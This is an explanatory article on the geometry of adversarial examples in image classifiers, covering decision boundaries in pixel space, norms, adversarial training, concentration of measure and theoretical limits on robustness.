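# Class regions in pixel space, their boundaries, and the fragility of image classifications

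## Images as points, classes as regions, and the boundaries between them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. A trained classifier returns a label for every possible image of the right size, even white noise. It therefore divides the set of all such images into regions, each with its own label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. A correctly labelled photograph often lies so close to one of these boundaries that a change no person would notice moves it across and gives it a wrong label.

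Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this behaviour in every network they tried and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that it occurs mainly because the networks are nearly linear. Earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

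### Pixel space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The values usually run from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts each of them between 0 and 1. The D values of an image, listed in a fixed order, are then the coordinates of a point x in pixel space, which is the D-dimensional unit cube [0,1]^D.

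The dimension of pixel space, D, depends on the images. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, has greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, so D = 784. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so D = 3,072. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. Researchers commonly use it with a thousand classes and colour images of 224×224 pixels, so D = 150,528.

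Every edge of the CIFAR-10 cube has length 1, but its longest diagonal has length √3,072, about 55.4, and two points picked at random lie about 22.6 apart. The distances of 1 and 0.1 that come up below are small by comparison.

### Class regions and boundaries

For an image x, a classifier with k classes computes k scores, f_1(x) to f_k(x), and returns the class with the highest one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

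p(c|x) = exp f_c(x) / (exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_k(x)).

The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, so the class region of "cat" is the set of all points where the cat score is highest. The definition does not require these points to look like cats, or the region to be in one piece.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x). One equation in D coordinates normally removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary is a surface of dimension D−1, like a line dividing a plane or a sheet dividing a room. A degenerate classifier whose scores tie over a whole solid region would be an exception. The label changes only on the part of this surface where i and j are the two highest-scoring classes, because where a third class scores higher than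 both, a tie between them doesn't affect the output.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies a smaller set than the class region, keeping only the points to which a classifier assigns class c with probability above 0.9, {x : p(c|x) > 0.9}. This is the confident region of class c. It does not touch the decision boundary, because the two leading classes tie there and neither can have a probability above 0.5. Inside the confident region every other class has a probability below 0.1, so the score for c exceeds every other score by more than ln 9, about 2.2. The threshold is a choice, and its effect depends on the network. According to the paper, ordinary networks often assign a probability of 95% or more to the images they classify correctly, while networks hardened against adversarial examples assign only 60 to 70%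 to the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly. A typical test image that a hardened network classifies correctly is therefore in its class region but outside the confident region.

A confident region has dimension D in the geometrical sense, provided that it is not empty and the classifier is continuous, as neural networks in normal use are. For example, if the threshold for confidence is 0.9 and p(c|x) is 0.93 at some point, then by continuity the probability stays above 0.9 within some small distance of that point in all D directions. When a paper gives a confident region a dimension below D, it means an effective dimension, which is a statistical estimate of how many directions a sample of the region's points spreads over. A needle one unit long and a thousandth of a unit thick is three-dimensional, but points sampled from it vary almost entirely in one direction, so its effective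 dimension is close to 1.

The literature calls the confident region a "perceptual manifold", which is easily confused with the data manifold. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the common assumption that most of pixel space holds invalid inputs and that the interesting ones lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces, usually called the data manifold. The data manifold, if it exists, is a property of natural images and does not depend on any classifier. The confident region depends on the particular network, and retraining would change it. A cat photograph can belong to both sets, but a patch of noise that a network labels "cat" with probability 0.99 belongs only to that network's confident region.

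### Three ways to measure a change

Adding a list of numbers δ to an image moves its point from x to x + δ. How large the move is depends on the yardstick, and three are in common use. The L0 size of a change is the number of pixels it alters; Serban and colleagues count a pixel as altered if any of its three colour values differs. The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value, however many values change. (L0 is not a norm in the strict sense, because halving a change leaves its L0 size as it was. Everyone calls it one anyway.)

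Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show how far the yardsticks can disagree:

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The single-pixel change and the change to many pixels have almost the same Euclidean length. The single-pixel change is a thousand times smaller in L0 but about thirty times larger in L∞. Whether a change is small therefore depends on the norm. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all points within distance ε of x, and its shape also depends on the norm. An L2 ball is round, and an L∞ ball is a cube.

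### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the boundary has an exact formula. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of D weights and b is a constant. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, a flat surface perpendicular to the vector w.

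A change r turns the score into f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r. To reach the boundary, r has to cancel the score, so w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r can never exceed ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂ in size. No change shorter than |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ will do, then, and the change r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂² does the job at exactly that length. The boundary distance is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

and the shortest way to the boundary runs straight along w, the normal direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their method for measuring boundary distances on this formula. They also give the version for L∞, which divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, and moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

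Now put in numbers. Let D = 3,072, let every weight be +1 or −1, and let an image have a score of 50. Since ‖w‖₂ is 55.4, the boundary is 0.90 away in L2. In L∞ it is 50/3,072 = 0.016 away, a little over four of the 255 brightness levels. Each colour value contributes next to nothing, and 3,072 contributions in the right direction add up to 50. A step of length 0.90 in a random direction does almost nothing by comparison: it typically shifts the score by about 0.9, upwards as often as downwards. To use up the whole 50 in a typical random direction, the step would have to be about 50 units long, nearly the full diagonal of the cube. (The formula ignores the walls of the cube. A pixel that is already white cannot get any whiter, so the true distance within pixel space can be somewhat longer.)

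This is the general reason adversarial examples can coexist with a more familiar kind of stability, though I would not call it a full explanation of them.

A small change along the normal can push an image near the boundary across it, while much larger changes in nearly every other direction leave it on the same side. Szegedy's group saw this contrast with a linear classifier on MNIST. Tailored changes averaging 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise averaging 1.0 per pixel left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

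With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one hyperplane for each pair, and each class region is a polyhedron. The distance from x to the boundary is the distance to the nearest face, which is the smallest value of |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ over all rival classes k. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be closer if its ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ is large enough.

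Real networks have curved or many-sided boundaries, but the formula still holds locally. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, use the fact that networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component, are piecewise linear, so the scores are exactly linear within each piece. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method does not guarantee the shortest change, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) showed that it typically overshoots. Even so, in 2015 it found average distances of 2 to 3% of the image's own Euclidean length for two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.2 to 0.3% for two ImageNet networks, though all four networks are now more than a decade old.

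A network can be confident about an image close to a boundary, because the formula for distance divides the lead in score by how steeply that lead can fall. A lead of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9 between two classes, but if the lead falls by 20 per unit of length, the boundary is only 0.11 away.

### One correct label and the labels around it

When a classifier correctly labels a test photograph "cat", the result covers only one point in pixel space. Test accuracy is calculated from such results, so it doesn't measure how the classifier labels nearby points. If each of the 3,072 colour values stored for a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to eight levels in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings and the image has 17^3,072 variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

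People expect a classifier to give nearby images the same label, because imperceptible changes do not turn cats into trucks. Bastani and colleagues formalized this expectation. A classifier is robust at x to radius ε if every point within L∞ distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The smallest ε at which this fails is the classifier's pointwise robustness at x, which is the L∞ distance from x to the nearest boundary. This condition compares labels only with each other, not with the true label, so a classifier can be robust around an image and still mislabel every point in that neighbourhood. To be correct throughout the neighbourhood, it must give x the right label and give every other point the same one.

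An adversarial example breaks the second requirement: it is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that it gets a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r that gives x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping it inside the cube. Much of the later work instead sets a limit ε on the size of the change and accepts any change within it. Either way, the change must be small enough to leave the true label the same, so ε can't sensibly be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if each value can change by more than 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

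*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Its public leaderboard allows changes of up to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and up to 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Geometrically, an image counts towards robust accuracy if it lies in the correct class region and its distance to the boundary is greater than ε, the largest allowed change. Ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy, includes every image in the correct region, whatever its distance to the boundary.

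A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. If the earlier linear classifier with weights of ±1 gives every test image a score of 50 on the correct side, its clean accuracy is 100%. But every image is then 0.016 from the boundary in L∞, which is within the budget of 8/255, or 0.031. If we ignore the walls of the cube, every image therefore has an adversarial example, and robust accuracy is 0%. Real networks come close to this extreme. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

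Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network, because that would require searching the whole ball around each image. For L-norm balls the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks, which are programs that search for changes that make the network misclassify an image, and count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the others failed. Weak attacks have made many defences look better than they were, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Other methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that it is often well below the true value. They also caution that robustness to small changes in these norms is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

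### Training against the worst nearby point

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, at the training images themselves. Nothing in that procedure pays directly for keeping the boundary at a distance. Adversarial training changes the target. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

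where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, L for the loss and y for the correct label. The inner maximum looks for the worst point in the ball around each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to do better at that point.

In practice the inner search is approximate. Mądry's group start from a random point in the ball and take several steps, each moving every colour value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, they bring the point back into it. They then train the network on the points where the search ends. The quality of the search matters, because networks trained against a single large step learned to withstand that step but remained defenceless against the longer search.

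The size of the network also matters. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with a drawing where a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares around them. Separating the squares takes a much more complicated curve. In their experiments, small networks could not learn such a boundary, and some gave every image the same label. A large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack at 8/255.

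That was in 2017; *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at the same budget. Across the 98 models in that category, clean accuracy is on average 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The gap between the best model's two figures means that at least 18 of every 100 test images are on the correct side of the boundary but within 8/255 of it.

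## Two concentric spheres: why rare errors can lie close to almost every point

A good classifier mislabels few test images, yet most of the images it gets right have a mislabelled point very close by. This is hard to explain for photographs, because nobody has a formula for the set of all cat pictures or for the ideal boundary around it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore made up a task with exact formulas for the classes and the ideal boundary between them.

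### The task and the errors

Every data point lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin of n-dimensional space, and the classifier has to tell which one. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere has radius 1.3. Half of the points lie on each sphere, spread evenly over its surface. Comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 is enough to classify every point correctly. New data are also easy to generate, since rescaling a vector of n random Gaussian numbers to length 1 or 1.3 gives a random point on the corresponding sphere.

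In the main experiment, n was 500. Gilmer's group trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. The network labelled all 20 million correctly, so its true error rate is unknown, but the group estimates that it is below one in 10 million.

The group then searched for errors with an attack much like the stepwise search used in adversarial training, except that it moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the true label could not change. Every error the attack found was therefore a valid data point. This rules out a popular explanation of the time, that adversarial examples are points off the data manifold.

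The nearest error found from a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away. By comparison, two random points on that sphere lie about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

The effect depended on the dimension. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to train a network that made no errors on the data. The attack found no errors in any of the dimensions tried below 100, although it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

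### Right answers from wrong numbers

A second, simpler network shows how a classifier can pass 20 million tests and still be wrong somewhere near almost every point. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

Along axis i the ellipsoid extends to a distance of 1/√αᵢ. To separate the spheres it must stay between 1 and 1.3 in every direction, so the network is perfect exactly when each αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, training found such a solution. With a million training points the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while its histogram is captioned with 394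 and 10⁻¹¹.)

For a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the αs. If that average is about 0.8, the sum stays well below 1 even though many individual αs exceed 1. Errors occur only at points whose coordinates are unusually large along the axes with large αs. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but an attack can move a point in that direction.

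More training does not necessarily help. When Gilmer's group started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further, the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and a few badly warped directions barely raise it.

### Concentration of measure

In high-dimensional space, a set with a modest share of the volume lies close to almost every other point. The small distances follow from this property, which is called concentration of measure and is easiest to see on a sphere.

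We can call any direction north and a point's coordinate in that direction its height. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the squared height averages 1/n, and a typical height is about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. Since any direction could be north, the same is true for every equator.

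Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and these errors form a cap around the north pole. In 500 dimensions the heights follow a Gaussian bell curve very closely, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap must therefore come down to a height of 0.104, almost to the equator. A point on the equator is about 0.10 from an error. A point at height −0.104 is about 0.21 from an error, and only 1% of the sphere lies lower, so 99% of the sphere is within 0.21 of an error. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the area ends at height 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

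Gathering the errors into a cap is the best a classifier can do. An isoperimetric theorem, which Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977, shows that of all sets with a given share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. Scattering the errors in patches only brings them nearer to more points. From this Gilmer and colleagues derive their main theorem. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least 0.5, the mean distance d to the nearest error satisfies

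d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The O stands for a constant factor, but when the group simulated actual caps, Φ⁻¹(p)/√n was a close match without that factor. The only property of the classifier in the formula is its accuracy.

For n = 500, the mean distance can be at most 0.10 at an error rate of 1%. At one error in 10 million, the limit is 0.23, which is above the measured distance of 0.18. The limit grows very slowly as errors become rarer. It doubles from 0.10 only when the error rate falls to about two in a million, and even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ it is 0.41.

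The group also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes, and compared error rate and distance at various times during training. Wherever errors were frequent enough to count, the mean distance from the data to the boundary was close to the largest the theorem permits for that error rate. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters did no better or worse by this measure than the simple quadratic network.

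The theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable on this task, because it does not apply to a classifier without errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a near-perfect classifier that also withstands attack. The construction links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all linked to one another, while points on the outer sphere, typically 1.84 apart, have no links. Standard networks could also have represented a good boundary, but training did not produce one.

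### Error in noise and distance to the boundary

Noisy copies of a single photograph lie close to a sphere centred on the original, though photographs in general do not lie on a sphere. If each of the photograph's D colour values receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the length of the noise vector is close to σ√D, which is the sphere's radius. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to extend the argument to real networks.

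Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and r away. As with any linear classifier, only the part of a change that runs along the normal brings the image closer to the boundary. For Gaussian noise, that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The label changes when this number exceeds r, and so

error rate in noise = Φ(−r/σ).

If the noise has σ = 0.1, which shifts a typical colour value by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, and the error rate is 1%, then r = 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, with D = 3,072, the noise vector is about 5.54 long. The image keeps its label under 99 out of 100 random changes of that length, but a chosen change of length 0.23, more than 20 times shorter, is enough to alter the label. Spread evenly over the image, the chosen change is about one brightness level per colour value.

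To see whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies of each test image. They then used an attack to estimate the distance from the image to the nearest error, and compared the two figures with the flat-boundary formula. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers of the time, some with ordinary training and some trained on noisy images, plus one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with boundaries farther away than its errors in noise would suggest.

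Single images fit the formula less closely. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would mislabel 38% of the noisy copies. The paper reports only the poodle share, so we cannot tell whether the indri boundary was flat too.

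The formula doesn't explain why a network misclassifies any noisy images. The error rate on noisy images and the distance to the boundary are two measurements of the same boundary, so their agreement makes the short distance less surprising but doesn't explain its cause.

A stricter result holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies instead of the clean image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary attains this maximum. Ford and colleagues tested five networks and found that all of them were already close to this maximum. A large increase in the distance around noisy images therefore requires fewer errors in noise. Even with noise of σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

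The clean image has no such guarantee, as one network trained on MNIST shows. Adversarial training had made it robust to small L∞ changes, apparently because it had learned to turn every pixel black or white. But at σ = 0.3 it labelled 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network, so its boundary was evidently not flat at that scale.

A greater boundary distance also does not protect against every other kind of change. On a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, with large gains against noise, but accuracy on the images with the most severely altered contrast fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Altering the contrast moves an image far in a specific direction, and the relation between random noise and the nearest boundary gives no information about that direction.

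### Impossibility results and their assumptions

Several groups have tried to prove that no classifier of images could avoid adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work directly in the cube [0,1]^D. They assume that the images of a class have a bounded probability density, at most U times that of a uniform distribution over the cube, and that the classifier gives this class at most half of the cube. Then a random image of the class is either mislabelled already or within L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

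1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for more than 99.9% of the class's images in any dimension. For CIFAR-10, that length is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal.

Real classes do not fill the cube evenly, so U can be enormous. If a class is uniform but each of its 3,072 colour values is confined to half of the permitted range, it occupies 2^−3,072 of the cube, and U = 2^3,072. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18.4, which is more than the typical distance between two random images of that class, about 11.3. Photographs are far more restricted than this class, because their surfaces are smooth and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

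The guarantees are even weaker for other norms. In L∞, the bound is mostly uninformative on the cube, because only changes smaller than 1 are of interest there. For changes to a few coordinates, the probability bound is 1 − 2U exp(−k²/D), where k is the number of coordinates changed. Even in the ideal case of U = 1, the bound reaches 90% of a class only when about 96 of 3,072 coordinates can change, so this theorem cannot explain why changing one pixel can change a label.

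Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that high dimension itself causes the vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged relative to the image's Euclidean length. Doubling a digit's width and height doubles both its Euclidean length and the length of the change needed to alter its classification. At 56×56 pixels, MNIST has 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with and without adversarial training. The group attributes this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to a smaller U.

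Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the density problem by assuming that every image comes from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, meaning that two lists a distance t apart produce images at most Lt apart, for some constant L. Concentration then applies to the Gaussian lists, and smoothness carries it over to the images. If no class has more than half of the images, more than 80% of images are within 2L of an image with another label. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so the change needed to reach another label is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

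The argument covers every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people do withstand small changes, then natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Their theorem therefore constrains models of images as much as it constrains classifiers.

They also calculated values for the limit, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, at least a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's own length. When they tested an ordinarily trained network, a quarter of images had one within 0.02%, 500 times closer than the theorem requires. For an adversarially trained network the distance was 0.2%, still 50 times closer. Part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of smoothness, but a limit so far above the measured distances explains little about why they are so small.

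*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a more general objection. Proofs by concentration rely on most points of a high-dimensional blob lying near its edge. Natural images may be very atypical points of the blob, and if they all lie near the centre, the proofs do not apply to them.

### Measuring concentration in image data

Whether a collection of images is concentrated is something one can test. Gilmer's group made a first attempt on MNIST by looking for a set that contains 1% of the digits and is nevertheless far from the rest. They used half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat cut, and compared them with the errors of two actual networks:

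| Set of errors on MNIST | Share of digits | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, cut across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space, cut across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinarily trained network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

On the sphere all directions are alike, so every half-space with 1% of the points is equally close to the rest. Digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so their distance from the errors depends heavily on where the errors lie. The adversarially trained network made twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but its errors were almost four times as far from the digits, though the true distance may be smaller than the attack's estimate. On the spheres, the theorem implies that a network already near the limit could not make more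 errors and also have them lie farther away.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a given error rate α and distance ε, they define the concentration of a dataset as the smallest share of images that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of the images. The errors of a classifier with error rate α form such a set, so at least this share of images must lie within ε of an error. One minus this share is the highest robust accuracy that concentration permits, which the paper calls the intrinsic robustness.

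Nobody can search all possible sets, so the method searches a simpler family, such as the regions left after cutting out a number of boxes, and checks the result on fresh images. Each set it finds gives a lower bound for the limit on robustness. In most settings, the best networks of 2019 were far below the limit.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which are the optimal sets for some Gaussian distributions. For CIFAR-10 and L∞ changes of up to 8/255, this raised the estimate of the limit from about 82% to above 93%. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches about 75%. The comparison is not exact because the limit depends on the assumed error rate, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 18 points. The paper concludes that concentration is not the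 main cause of the fragility of image classifiers, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that other factors may contribute to the gap.

Even the 93% figure may be too high. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores the labels, so it lets the errors form any set, including one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. A half-space is a convenient choice for hypothetical errors on CIFAR-10, but there is no reason to expect a trained network's errors to form one. With realistic errors, the attainable robustness could be well below 93%.

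The concentration of the images cannot force every classifier with a few per cent of errors down to nearly the 0% of an ordinarily trained network, because adversarially trained networks have reached 75% on the same images.

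## Natural images as a thin sheet in pixel space: where the boundary runs

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks learn from the same photographs, so the gap in their robustness must come from the boundaries they learn. A popular account of the boundary an ordinary network learns starts from the data manifold, a thin sheet in pixel space that natural images supposedly lie on or near. Test images show only how the boundary sorts points on this sheet, so the boundary can run anywhere else in pixel space, including right alongside the sheet, without affecting the test results.

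### Room between the classes

A better boundary is possible in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than a typical adversarial change. A classifier could use this gap by giving every point the label of the nearest image. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an image of a cat shifted by less than r is still within r of a cat image and more than r from every image of another class, so it keeps the label "cat". The same holds for all other images, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to radius r.

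But the rule needs every image of each class, including images nobody has taken yet. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves a similar existence result but notes that it does not show how easily a network could learn such a function from examples. The function in the proof would probably do badly on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data. More classes may increase the difficulty because, as *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests, they make the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images more likely to come close to one another.

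These reasons explain why a robust boundary is hard to learn, but not why ordinary training puts the boundary so close to the images when there is a wide gap to put it in.

### Right on the sheet, wrong beside it

The codimension of a set is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the set. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, and a thin wire has codimension 2. If CIFAR-10 photographs lay on a 128-dimensional sheet, the sheet's codimension would be 3,072 − 128 = 2,944, and 2,944 independent directions would lead off the sheet at every photograph. The concentric spheres of Gilmer's group have codimension 1.

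Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and surround it with a tube of all points within a distance ε. An attacker may start from any image on the manifold and move it by up to ε in any direction, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere in the tube. The tube has as many dimensions as pixel space, however few the manifold has. Ordinary test images come only from the manifold, so a classifier can label all of them correctly and still have adversarial examples right next to them, where its boundary cuts through the tube.

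Adversarial training tries to fix this by training on the balls of radius ε around the training images. One of the paper's theorems concerns how much of the tube these balls cover. It assumes a k-dimensional manifold M with finite volume in d-dimensional space, a finite set of N training points on M, and Euclidean distance. The radius ε must also not exceed the distance from M to its medial axis, the set of points that have two or more nearest points on M. (This excludes manifolds that bend so sharply, or come so close to themselves, that the tube would overlap itself.) The covered share of the tube is then at most

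π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · N ε^k / vol(M),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n!. If the codimension d − k grows and everything else stays fixed, this bound goes to zero.

For example, suppose M is a flat ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.5 and 50,000 training points, the balls cover less than two trillionths of the tube, because in high dimensions most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. Half of this tube lies more than 0.9997ε from the sheet. At that distance, a ball around a training point extends sideways by only about 0.02ε, so a point near the edge is covered only if a training image lies almost exactly beneath it. To cover the whole tube, the number of training points would have to grow at least as fast as (d−k)^(k/2), which is the fifth power of the codimension in this example.

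A nearest-neighbour classifier makes better use of the same data. It gives each point the label of the closest training image, so each training image also determines the labels of points far above and below the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare it with a method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls around the training images. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier for the same robustness, which is at least 32 times as many when k is 10.

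Adversarially trained networks do better than this comparison suggests. The best of them withstand attacks on most CIFAR-10 test images, which they never saw in training. The theorem shows that the training balls can't account for this success, so it must come from how the networks extend their labels beyond the balls.

### Tilting a flat boundary

Even a linear classifier can have a boundary that is right on the sheet and very close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how. Take a direction x that separates cats from dogs, with cats at x = 1 and dogs at x = −1, and a direction z in which images hardly vary at all, with a standard deviation of 0.001 around zero. The upright boundary x = 0 is at a distance of 1 from every image. Now tilt it by an angle θ towards the z direction, so that an image's signed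 distance from the boundary becomes

x cos θ + z sin θ.

At θ = 89°, the first term is 0.017 for a cat and −0.017 for a dog, and the second is typically about 0.001 in size. The boundary is now 57 times closer, but accuracy stays at 100% because an image would change its label only if its z value were more than 17 standard deviations from zero. The shortest path across the boundary, which used to run along x from cats towards dogs, now runs almost entirely along z, where neither class varies much.

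If the images don't vary along z at all, any tilt short of 90° leaves every label unchanged. Tanay and Griffin also give a formula for a less favourable case, where the images form a single Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary, so many lie very near it. If the variance is 1 along x and 10⁻⁶ along z, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of the images but brings the boundary about six times closer to an image with a given x.

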